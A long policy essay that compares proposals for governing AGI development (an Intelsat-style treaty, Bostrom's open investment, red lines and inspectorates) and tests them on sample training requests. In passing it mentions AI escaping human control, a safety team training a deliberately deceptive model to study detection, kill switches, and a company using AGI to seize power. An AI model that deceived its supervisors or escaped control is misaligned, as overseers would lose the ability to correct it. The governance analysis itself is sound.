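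The Americans also made concessions on rival systems. A declassified memorandum in the National Archives recommends instructing COMSAT to vote against a proposal that would have required a European regional system to consult Intelsat but not obtain its approval. The permanent agreement nevertheless required only consultation. A country that planned a separate international system had to inform the Assembly, which could give its opinion within six months but could not forbid the plan.

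Intelsat's near-monopoly depended mainly on the United States controlling launches and wanting to keep competitors out, rather than on the treaty. The United States was the only founding member with suitable rockets, and in 1965 an American directive barred launches of competing communications satellites from the country. France and Germany flew their own satellite in 1974, on an American rocket. Europe's Ariane launcher followed in 1979, and a European satellite network was operating by 1983. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat as well.

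Fibre-optic cables took much of the remaining telephone traffic, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's original motive for the venture. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. By 2024 the satellite operator SES was planning to buy it for $3.1 billion, according to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024).

### The draft treaty for AGI

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have important parts of the chip supply chain. MacAskill concedes that this excludes most of humanity and is unjust, but believes a small group like this may be the only one that could agree. Other governments and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later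 by buying shares.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Governments yes, companies no |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not carried out unauthorised frontier training or attacked a member. The project would divide half of the 10% equally among such countries and the other half by population. India, the world's most populous country, would get a little under 1%. Countries in good standing could also buy access to the project's released models and trade in AI products, while those not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

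Members would accept a compute threshold of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in nine and a half months. Training a model with more compute would require the project's permission and oversight to verify that the model could not automate much AI research. The project could change the threshold later. MacAskill's own summary of the plan is stricter, with members banning all frontier training outside the project.

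The project would contract out model development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and it would own the resulting models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The summary also includes kill switches and encrypted weights divided among the founders, to make it harder for the United States to seize the project once AGI exists.

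Votes would be proportional to equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but "major decisions" would need two-thirds. The draft's list of these covers:

- which laboratory gets the development contract;
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers build into the AI;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies;
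- whether to exclude a willing applicant from membership, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the project's agreements.

Another clause requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying further development to safety measures. Most of these decisions concern companies, finished models and membership. The list doesn't include the start of a training run or the budget.

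### Counting the votes

If all 100 points of equity carried votes, the United States could decide every ordinary matter alone with its 52 points. For a major decision, it would need almost 15 more. The eight other founders hold 15 in total, which would bring the vote to 67%, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. If every founder agreed, the other members, including China, France and India, could not block them even by voting together. But if a founder with more than a third of a point disagreed, the remaining founders would need votes from non-founders.

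The eight allied founders could not block a major decision by themselves. Even if all eight voted against the United States, it could still win with votes from later investors. To block the decision, the allies would need outside help, such as another 18 or 19 points from governments that had bought shares.

These results assume that every point carries a vote. The draft gives companies no votes and does not specify whether votes attached to unsold shares, or to shares held by companies, are excluded from the total. If they are, the American percentage of the vote rises. Because 52 is two-thirds of 78, the United States could take major decisions alone whenever 78 points or fewer carried votes.

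| Which shares carry votes | Voting points | American share |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% |
| Everything sold, with companies holding 22 points | 78 | 66.7% |
| Only shares issued at the start, before any sales | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares, before any sales | 67 | 77.6% |

On the third reading, the United States would start with a two-thirds majority and keep it until other governments had bought more than one point. The last row shows the result if countries in good standing have shares but no votes. That is plausible, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and the summary reserves board seats for countries that have made more than 1% of the investment. Outside governments would then have to buy more than 11 points before the United States needed anyone else's agreement.

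MacAskill probably did not intend this. The summary says there would be "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions, which would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Any four allies could therefore block a major decision, however the equity was divided. But this second condition appears only in the summary and the explanatory table. The draft treaty itself requires only two-thirds of the votes, so if governments signed it as written, the allies would lack their best protection.

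The negotiators could fix this in a sentence or two by adding the missing condition or by copying the 1964 rule, which required a set number of votes beyond the largest member's and so worked however the shares changed. They could also define the total from which the two-thirds is calculated. The errors matter because a reader who looked only at the 52% figure would wrongly conclude that the United States needed allies for every major decision.

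### Who could approve a training run

If an American company outside the project applied to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a simple majority would apparently be enough to approve the run, because approval of outside runs is not on the list of major decisions. The United States has a simple majority, so it could approve the run even if all eight other founders objected. It could also refuse permission to a Korean company that asked for a run of the same size.

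The draft could also be read differently, because it makes "enforcement" of the project's agreements a major decision. The Koreans might argue that deciding who may exceed the threshold is part of enforcement. The draft names no court or arbitrator to settle this, whereas the members of the original Intelsat agreed to submit legal disputes to an impartial tribunal.

Changes to the threshold are also missing from the list. The draft lets the project set the number, so the United States could presumably raise it to 10^28 FLOP by itself, so that the Korean company no longer needs permission, or lower it and bring in dozens of smaller developers. Because the treaty expressly allows the number to vary, such a change probably wouldn't count as an amendment, which would need two-thirds, though a member could object that it does.

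The project's own training runs raise a similar problem. Allies might have a say in which company gets the contract and in the general safety policy, but not in whether a particular run starts, how large it is or whether it pauses. They would vote on the finished model only before its deployment, and the draft does not define "deployment". A laboratory might use a new model for its own research months before offering it to customers. If that use does not count as deployment, the United States could allow it without its allies' agreement, at the stage when MacAskill thinks the ability to slow down would be most valuable.

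The 1964 treaty had stronger safeguards here. It required allied votes on budgets, large contracts and launches, the decisions that turned money into hardware. A training run is the closest thing to a launch in an AGI project. Adding "runs above a stated size" and "the annual budget" to MacAskill's list would give the allies roughly the same say that Canada, Japan and the Europeans had under the treaty.

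The draft also has no equivalent of COMSAT's duties as manager or of the rule for sharing capacity. Its management section is a single sentence about hiring companies. The draft does not specify who would choose between two contractors that wanted the same cluster in the same month. The United States could decide by majority vote on the board of governors, but a board is poorly suited to scheduling machines.

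### What Washington would gain

MacAskill argues that the United States would benefit from joining. Other countries would share the cost, their researchers would be more willing to help, and their companies would promise the United States first access to their chips and chipmaking equipment. American experts who would hesitate to work for a purely national project might join an international one and accept its security rules. The United States would also largely control the resulting monopoly on AGI.

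Cost is probably the weakest of these. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would contribute 52% and its eight allies 15% together. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far more than the $200 billion that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for the leading machine's hardware. At $1 trillion, the allies would contribute $150 billion, or about $19 billion each if they split it evenly. At $200 billion, they would contribute $30 billion in all. Even $150 billion is a fraction of what the biggest American companies may spend in 2026 without allied funding.

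The supply chain is a better argument for a treaty. The United States did not depend on other countries for satellite technology, whereas AI developers need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. A treaty could guarantee American access to both, encourage ASML and TSMC to expand, and keep the best chips away from rivals. But the United States already has most of the world's AI compute without a treaty, so the guarantee would be valuable mainly if allies might otherwise withhold supplies.

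In MacAskill's plan, the allies could threaten to refuse to sell equipment to the United States, sell it to China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI. They could also buy chips for a rival project of their own, much as European governments created Airbus as a rival in aviation. In the extreme case, they could attack data centres. MacAskill accepts that many of these steps look far-fetched today but thinks governments would behave very differently if they expected AGI soon.

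He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because Washington would give up so little under the treaty: "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". This is a reasonable argument that the United States would sign, but it weakens the case for the allies to join. The United States would give up little by accepting the 52% share and the simple majority, but rather more by accepting the terms that would protect the allies, such as the kill switches and the consent of two-thirds of founders. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might plausibly reject the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

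Much would depend on whether American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress accelerates sharply. MacAskill thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case they would care more about sharing costs, and would find the allies' more extreme threats hard to believe. Leaders who expected an explosion would concede much more to avoid a conflict with allies. But they might also decide to share nothing, since a few months of exclusive control would be worth more than any contribution from abroad. MacAskill considers an agreement more likely if leaders expect an explosion, which is plausible but depends on their fear of the allies outweighing the temptation to go alone.

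The United States needed other countries' cooperation for the original Intelsat. They would not have seen the network as a cooperative achievement if the Americans had imposed it on them, and their governments had to assign radio frequencies and permit ground stations on their territory. By contrast, a data centre in Texas can serve customers abroad without ground stations in their countries, and an AGI developed there would work whether or not other governments approved of it.

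American companies would be a further obstacle. Congress stopped AT&T in 1962 before it had built a global satellite system, but companies now already own nearly all the relevant chips and have paying customers. The government would have to forbid them to train large models outside the project or give them a reason to stop. The draft offers them contracts and non-voting shares. One company might accept a contract to build AGI at public expense, but its competitors would have no obvious reason to support a treaty that ended their work on frontier models.

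American officials have shown little sign so far of wanting such a treaty. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic governance because rivalry is growing and international institutions are weakening. Ball says brief opportunities for cooperation may appear later, and thinks Washington would be more likely to take them if it already had a working system at home. He expects private governance bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do. The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models also suggests that Washington's first instinct is to restrict its partners rather than give them votes.

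### What the allies would gain

MacAskill argues that if the United States will build AGI anyway, other countries can have a small say in it or none. European governments reasoned the same way about satellites in 1963. The 2026 cut-off makes the danger of having no say easier to imagine, and members would also receive a share of profits that might be enormous.

Members would also avoid a penalty. The draft lists the right to buy "H100s or better" as a benefit for members but not for outsiders in good standing. If that omission is deliberate, a country such as France could obey every rule, decline to buy shares and be unable to buy any leading AI chip, including models that Nvidia introduced in 2022. This would be a stronger reason to join than a small vote, and it would make joining less voluntary than the word "investor" suggests.

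The AGI proposal omits some of what made Intelsat attractive. Europeans joined Intelsat largely to learn the technology, and the treaty gave them access to inventions and technical data, as well as a chance to win contracts. Sharing the methods for building AGI would help thieves and competitors, so the draft leaves the intellectual property with the project and gives no member a right to use it. German companies might supply equipment without German engineers ever seeing how the model works. The project would probably leave the allies as dependent on the United States as before, whereas the Intelsat treaty helped reduce their dependence.

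MacAskill and Hadshar concede four differences between satellites and AGI. AGI's benefits could be far larger, its military uses matter more, governments have been less involved in its development, and the United States depends more on its allies. They think none of these differences invalidates the comparison and that some strengthen it. For example, a country might accept a poor share of something worth trillions even if it would refuse the same share of a telephone network.

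The most serious difference between Intelsat and an AGI version is probably military. During Intelsat's early years, armed forces built separate satellites for their secret traffic, so governments could cooperate on a civilian system without exposing their military ones. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. Civilian and military uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate, since the same weights that help a chemist could help to plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few trusted founders, perhaps only the Five Eyes. Limiting it to the Five Eyes would exclude the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the four founders that Forethought includes for their power over the chip supply.

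MacAskill leaves Taiwan, the most important supplier, off even the list of nine to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a discount in exchange for chip factories. But without Taiwan and TSMC, the allies would have less to threaten with in the negotiations, and Taiwan's government, which has the most to offer, would have no founder's vote.

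The allies would also lose bargaining power over time. MacAskill and Hadshar observe that the United States would need them less once it had enough chips to build AGI or had developed its own chip industry. The allies would therefore have to make their demands early and together, as the Europeans did in 1964. Eight governments with differing interests would be tempted to make separate deals. A fixed division of their 15% would discourage this, but the draft does not include one.

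Like the 1964 agreements, the draft is meant to be temporary. The members would replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. The Europeans could wait for better Intelsat terms because the American lead in satellites was likely to shrink, but an American lead in AGI might grow, and the allies would already have delivered the machines and the money by the time they renegotiated. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the note, because he now gives more weight to a slower intelligence explosion and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe enough.

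## No joint project: company development under shared ownership or international inspection

Other countries could also get a share of AGI without a treaty, by buying stock in the companies trying to build it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to "Intelsat for AGI" and other joint projects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), thinks today's industry is already fairly close to this model. Governments would mainly have to let more foreigners invest, promise not to seize the companies, and regulate them well.

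Supporters of international "red lines" want a treaty that forbids the most dangerous kinds of AI, with an inspectorate to check that everyone obeys it. They care less about who owns the companies.

### A company that anyone could buy into

Bostrom describes one version with a single leading company and another with several, and takes no position on which is better. In the single-company version, "AGI Corp" sells shares on a stock exchange (a US one in his main example). Private investors, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy them, including strategic rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could help the company get ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving competition law so that it could buy those competitors. Without these measures, the model looks much like the present industry.

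Some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The table adds a hypothetical number of shares in each class and assumes that every share earns the same profit.

| Class | Who might hold it | Shares issued | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 vote) | Anyone | 1 billion | 90.1% | 8.3% |
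| B (10 votes) | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 100 million | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| C (1,000 votes) | Founders and other key parties from those countries | 10 million | 0.9% | 83.3% |

With these numbers, a country that bought 20% of the shares, all of them Class A, would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. But he suggests in a footnote that the United States could offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports, so the votes might go mostly to its allies.

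### Who would decide on a training run

The company's managers would choose its training runs, as they do now. Shareholders in an American company elect the directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but they don't normally vote on operations. A foreign fund that disliked a training run could complain and vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but the run would probably have finished by then. Shareholders might still influence the company's general direction. Bostrom expects them to care about more than profit, since AGI would change their lives in other ways too.

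The host government could ban a product, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met certain standards, but the company would decide what to build within those limits. Bostrom leaves the details of regulation out of the paper, so he proposes no compute threshold or licensing procedure.

Other governments could regulate what the company sells in their countries, put diplomatic pressure on Washington and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory, but none of this would let them veto a training run in Texas.

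They might get that power through an optional technical measure. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages. Bostrom suggests this measure to protect investors if the United States tries to seize the company. Countries that held the keys could also use them to object to a run, though he doesn't propose this.

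### What a share protects

Bostrom worries that a government might seize an AGI company, because the company could earn enormous profits, matter greatly to national security and employ few people, or even be blamed for mass unemployment. He suggests that it protect itself as oil and mining firms do under unstable governments, for example by keeping some of its property abroad. Influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation.

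He argues that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would keep sharing atomic technology after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue.

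However, monetary compensation would not restore the influence over AGI that a government had bought shares to gain. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States seized the Black Hills of South Dakota in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty with the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land.

The United States could also hurt foreign shareholders without taking their shares. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models, so a foreign investor in the company would have kept the investment but lost the use of the models. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict exports in this way, and that rivals such as China would therefore probably continue their own projects, but he thinks a stake in the American company might make them somewhat less desperate to win.

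### Why Bostrom prefers it when time is short

Bostrom tentatively prefers open investment, largely because it would be faster. The companies already exist and can raise private money, so governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or find hundreds of billions of dollars first. The companies' owners would also resist investment less than a merger or nationalisation. A "CERN for AGI" would need a large public budget, might work more slowly than a company and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired worldwide. An "Intelsat for AGI" has some of the same problems, and AI companies may not want to become its contractors.

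A joint project would still have competitors unless governments banned frontier development everywhere else. Bostrom suggests that governments willing to do that might be equally willing to leave the work to one company in which they could all invest. He admits that they might accept such a ban more readily for a joint project, which would look more legitimate than a foreign company. They would also have a financial reason to prefer an Intelsat-style project, because an American company would pay most of its taxes to the United States.

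Bostrom's argument about fairness is weaker. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for the world's shareholdings. A national project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, would score 0.96. A project owned equally by a quarter of humanity would score 0.75, and any joint project whose benefits were spread evenly over more than about a tenth of the world's people would be more equal than current share ownership. The calculation therefore counts against an American Manhattan Project. Bostrom concedes that more inclusive arrangements than his are conceivable, but doubts that governments could set one up in time.

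Bostrom's own model would also have a problem if AI systems improved very quickly, because ordinary regulation could not keep up. He compares the people in charge to field commanders who must use their own judgement, and suggests putting government officials inside the company or setting up a board to watch it continuously. A few executives and officials might then make the most important decisions about training, whatever the shareholders thought.

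### Could one company seize power?

When Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader objected that it didn't address a company that tried to take over the world with its AGI. Bostrom replied that the paper's model has "two potential veto points", since the company can decline to build or release a system it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid the system. A government project modeled on the Manhattan Project would have only one such point, and officials might also use AGI to seize power. He added that the host government could monitor the companies closely.

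The reply works best against a company that acts openly. Executives planning a takeover would hide it, and they could use a new model inside the company without asking permission to release it. The officials Bostrom would place in the company might notice, but people who work closely with a company can come to share its interests. If the executives and the president wanted the same thing, neither would use their veto, and foreign shareholders have no veto. A joint project with a separate regulator, as Belfield proposes, would also have two veto points, so this argument favours open investment only over a project that answers to nobody outside its own government.

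Another reader had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of human extinction. This reader objected that the model would legitimise a vast windfall for the founders and early investors whose work had created the danger. Bostrom answered that governments could tax the windfall, perhaps with an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but said a tax near 100% would be confiscation and would break the model.

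### The case for red lines and an inspectorate

A red line is a ban that applies to everyone, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself onto other people's computers without permission. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Their letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warns that it may soon be hard for people to keep meaningful control of AI.

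Many supporters of red lines want an agency like the IAEA to enforce them, and some consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They argue that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, rather than research. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised to define when a model's risks would become intolerable, but no international body can hold them to it. A new laboratory would not change that, and it would probably trail the companies. Merging the companies might help, but their leaders are fierce rivals, and setting up a new agency looks much easier.

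Supporters therefore want governments to agree on the limits before creating the agency. Their precedents include the protection of the ozone layer. Countries signed a general convention in 1985, agreed to cut specific chemicals in 1987, and tightened the cuts as experts reviewed the evidence. The nuclear case fits this order less well, since the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

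The premise about research is only partly right. Inspectors would have to decide whether a model could escape human control, and no existing test is reliable enough to settle that. Red lines could allow time to develop better tests. But inspectors could develop them using the companies' models, so the need for better tests is not a reason for governments to build their own frontier model.

### The power to forbid and the power to choose

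Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, seal it, film it and compare the results with the declaration. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor. An AI agency that could refuse permission for a training run would be much more powerful than the IAEA. Belfield's proposed agency, which would certify national regulators, is closer to the IAEA model.

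Suppose such an agency received three training plans, for a drug discovery model, a cyberattack model and a set of models for safety experiments. The inspectors would compare each plan with the red lines, and might forbid the cyberattack model and clear the other two. Each cleared run would then take place only if a company wanted to pay for it. If nobody expected to make money from the safety experiments, they might never be run, because the inspectors could not order anyone to run them.

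A consortium whose cluster had room for only one of the three would have to rank them, and its members would disagree about how much a new cancer drug is worth compared with a better understanding of how models deceive people. But it could give the machines to the safety team even if no investor would, whereas an inspectorate can only prevent work and can't bring about work that the market neglects.

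The inspectorate's refusal would reach further because, like a refusal by MAGIC, it would apply in every country that had signed the treaty. The team could not rent chips from a company in those countries instead. To enforce the refusal, the inspectorate would need access to every large data centre there, while a consortium only has to monitor its own machines. But because the inspectorate would not build models, it would have no project of its own to protect, and its members would not need to negotiate about shares or profits.

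AI is also harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium long before anyone has made a bomb, but a model's abilities appear only during or after training. If a red line forbids an ability, inspectors may discover a violation too late. They could check a FLOP limit before training starts, but the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, as the history of MAGIC's threshold illustrates. A treaty would probably need to limit both abilities and FLOP.

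### What governments asked for in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments and the head of the United Nations made three appeals about frontier AI, none of which called for a joint developer.

On 21 September, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by the leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders want companies to test every frontier model before release and let independent evaluators examine it. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". When a threshold was crossed, this body would call a meeting of states, so it could not choose a training run and might not be able to forbid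 one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement.

France, Britain and Japan supported the Paris Call of 9 November. Six governments and ten companies signed it on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

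The signers of the Paris Call promise common evaluation methods, faster warnings about serious incidents and compliance with safety standards overseen by national authorities. Developers also promise to keep ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Each company would therefore keep the power to stop its own training runs, supervised by its own government. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the Call contains no deadline and no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it lacks teeth.

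The published copies also differ on an important point, verification. In the Dutch copy, the signers agree that they urgently need results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits verification, and neither copy names an international body to do it.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the third appeal on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He asked member states to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He wants them to finish it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline.

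Participants at the summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, the closest any proposal there came to pooled compute. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the pools as a way to give countries a basic level of computing power. Such pools could help a university in a poor country run and test models, but they would be far too small to train a frontier model. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. That would stop the model's use in Barbados but would not affect how an American company trained the next one.

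In a video message to the summit, President Macron went further than the Paris Call and proposed that companies be required to accept its principles before selling in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed. His idea would give governments a way to punish companies without a joint laboratory or an inspectorate, and a company as large as Google would have a strong reason to sign. But the principles are so general that a company could probably accept them and change very little.

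Governments have pursued joint research separately from these appeals. On 2 December Europe launched EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on "sovereign" AI, according to an announcement on the page of the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made other arrangements for governing AI. In September President Trump convened technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China supports the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. China describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation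 body* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an inspectorate that neither country joined could not enter the data centres that hold most of this compute.

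## Who would decide which projects run: the proposals tested on the same requests

The appeals that governments made in 2026 would leave companies to choose their own training runs. Most of the joint projects would move that choice to someone else, though their authors rarely follow a particular request through the rules. Five requests are enough to find most of the gaps:

- A university wants to train a drug-discovery model with 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about a month.
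- A company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP, a month's work for 100,000 H100s.
- A safety team wants to train a model that deceives its supervisors, so that it can study how to catch such models. It needs 10^23 FLOP, the same as the university.
- A member country's defence ministry wants to use a finished model to plan cyber operations.
- The consortium's own developers want to start a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy a million H100s for almost five months. If a proposal has no joint developer, this request comes from a company.

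All the applicants are in member countries. The university, the company and the safety team would use the consortium's machines if it accepts outside projects, and would otherwise rent their own.

| Proposal | Request | Who decides | Rule | Grounds | Can a refusal be contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Drug model, deceptive model | Laboratory's leadership | Expert panel advises; Executive Director has the last word | Serves the mission, could be transformative, unlikely to happen elsewhere | Not stated |
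| Centre for Future Generations | Company's model, on rented machines | Laboratory's leadership | Executive Director has the last word | Spare capacity | Not stated |
| Centre for Future Generations | Defence use | Nobody, if the model is open; otherwise leadership or member states | Weighted supermajority for significant releases | How risky the model is | Not stated |
| Centre for Future Generations | Largest run | Member states | Weighted supermajority | Not stated | Not stated |
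| Abecassis and colleagues | All training on shared machines | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Defence use | Founding members set the terms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Drug model, deceptive model | No permission needed | Below 10^24 FLOP | Size | Does not arise |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Company's model | Banned outside MAGIC | Above 10^24 FLOP | Size | Not stated |
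| Hausenloy and colleagues | Defence use | MAGIC; body not stated | Not stated | Poses no safety risk | Not stated |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Largest run | MAGIC; body not stated | Not stated | Less capable systems already proved safe | Not stated |
| Belfield | Drug model, deceptive model | No permission needed | Below 10^26 FLOP | Size | Does not arise |
| Belfield | Company's model, largest run | National regulator | Notification at first, later a permit | Risks are low enough | Courts oversee the regulator |
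| Belfield | Defence use | National regulator, when it approves release | Authorisation before release | Independent safety tests | Courts oversee the regulator |
| Forethought | Drug model, deceptive model, company's model | No permission needed | Below 10^27 FLOP | Size | Does not arise |
| Forethought | Defence use | Member governments, when they vote to deploy the model | Two-thirds of votes | No violation of sovereignty, no persecution | Not stated |
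| Forethought | Largest run | Member governments | Apparently a simple majority | An agreed scaling policy | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Drug model, deceptive model | American and Chinese inspectors | Both must consent in writing | Approved methods, full access to code and data | States have a dispute process |
| Scher and colleagues | Company's model, largest run | Banned, unless the Director-General makes an exception | The United States or China can veto an exception | The activity is safe | States have a dispute process |
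| Scher and colleagues | Defence use | No permission needed | Inspectors check that large clusters are not training | Not stated | Does not arise |
| Bostrom's open investment | All five | The developer itself | Host government can forbid | Not stated | Not stated |

The proposals differ most over the company's model. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the company could start the run without asking anyone. Belfield would eventually make it apply for a permit, and both MAGIC and the MIRI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban the run. Their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, although the authors worry about much the same dangers.

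The safety team could train a deceptive model without permission under the MAGIC, Belfield and Forethought proposals, because its 10^23 FLOP training run is below all three limits.

### Size alone, or purpose as well

A FLOP count doesn't show what data a model is trained on or what its goal is. A drug-discovery program might learn to propose molecules by earning points when they attach to a disease protein and losing points when they are toxic. If someone turns the toxicity penalty into a reward, the program will look for poisons. The network, the amount of data and the total of 10^23 FLOP can all stay the same, so any compute limit low enough to stop the poison model would also stop the drug model.

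Several people who propose size limits accept that these limits are second best. Scher and colleagues, like Belfield, see the appeal of regulating abilities directly, but settle for limits on FLOP because developers can't reliably know a model's abilities before they train it. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments about the meaning of words. But a bomb's danger depends largely on its yield, whereas the link between FLOP and danger is loose and changes whenever training methods improve.

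A size limit still helps applicants, because the university can work out before applying whether it needs permission, and an official who dislikes the university cannot change the answer.

MAGIC is the clearest case of a rule based on size alone. Its ban has no exception for the narrow systems that Hausenloy and colleagues promise to leave alone. If the university's next drug model needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the ban would apply even if the model could only design molecules. An exemption for narrow systems would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which systems are narrow. A model that reads medical papers, plans experiments and writes code to analyse the results might count as a drug-discovery model only because its owners describe it that way.

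Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their agreement, a run's size determines whether it needs review, and its purpose can make approval easier. Of the published treaty texts among these proposals, theirs has the most detailed approval procedure. Under Article IV, the university's government would have to report the run before it started, because 10^23 FLOP is above the lower threshold of 10^22. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and give or refuse written consent. Either side could also demand changes.

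The same article lets the agreement's technical body make exceptions for medical technology, safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception can create a "presumption of approval" for runs between the two thresholds, which should help the university. But the presumption applies to the technical body's approval, while the written consent has to come from the inspectors. Article IV does not make clear whether an inspector must follow the presumption. It also gives no complete list of reasons for refusing and sets no deadline for a decision. An inspector from China or the United States could apparently refuse the other country's drug model without explaining why.

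The university's method could matter as much as its purpose. If it started with a model that someone had trained before the agreement, its work would count as "post-training", for which the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. Its run would be exactly at that ceiling, and anything larger would be illegal without an exception. If it trained a model from scratch, it could use ten times as much compute. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the lower ceiling, since a powerful old model needs little extra training to become more dangerous. But for a drug laboratory, adapting an existing model is often cheaper.

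Judging a project's purpose gives officials more discretion because they have to predict what people will do later. An inspector who reads the university's code can confirm that it penalises toxic molecules, but has to guess whether anyone will reverse the penalty after the inspection. Two honest inspectors could disagree, and no measurement would settle it. That also makes bias hard to prove. An inspector from a country with a large pharmaceutical industry could call a foreign competitor's project risky, and the competitor would have trouble showing that this was a pretext.

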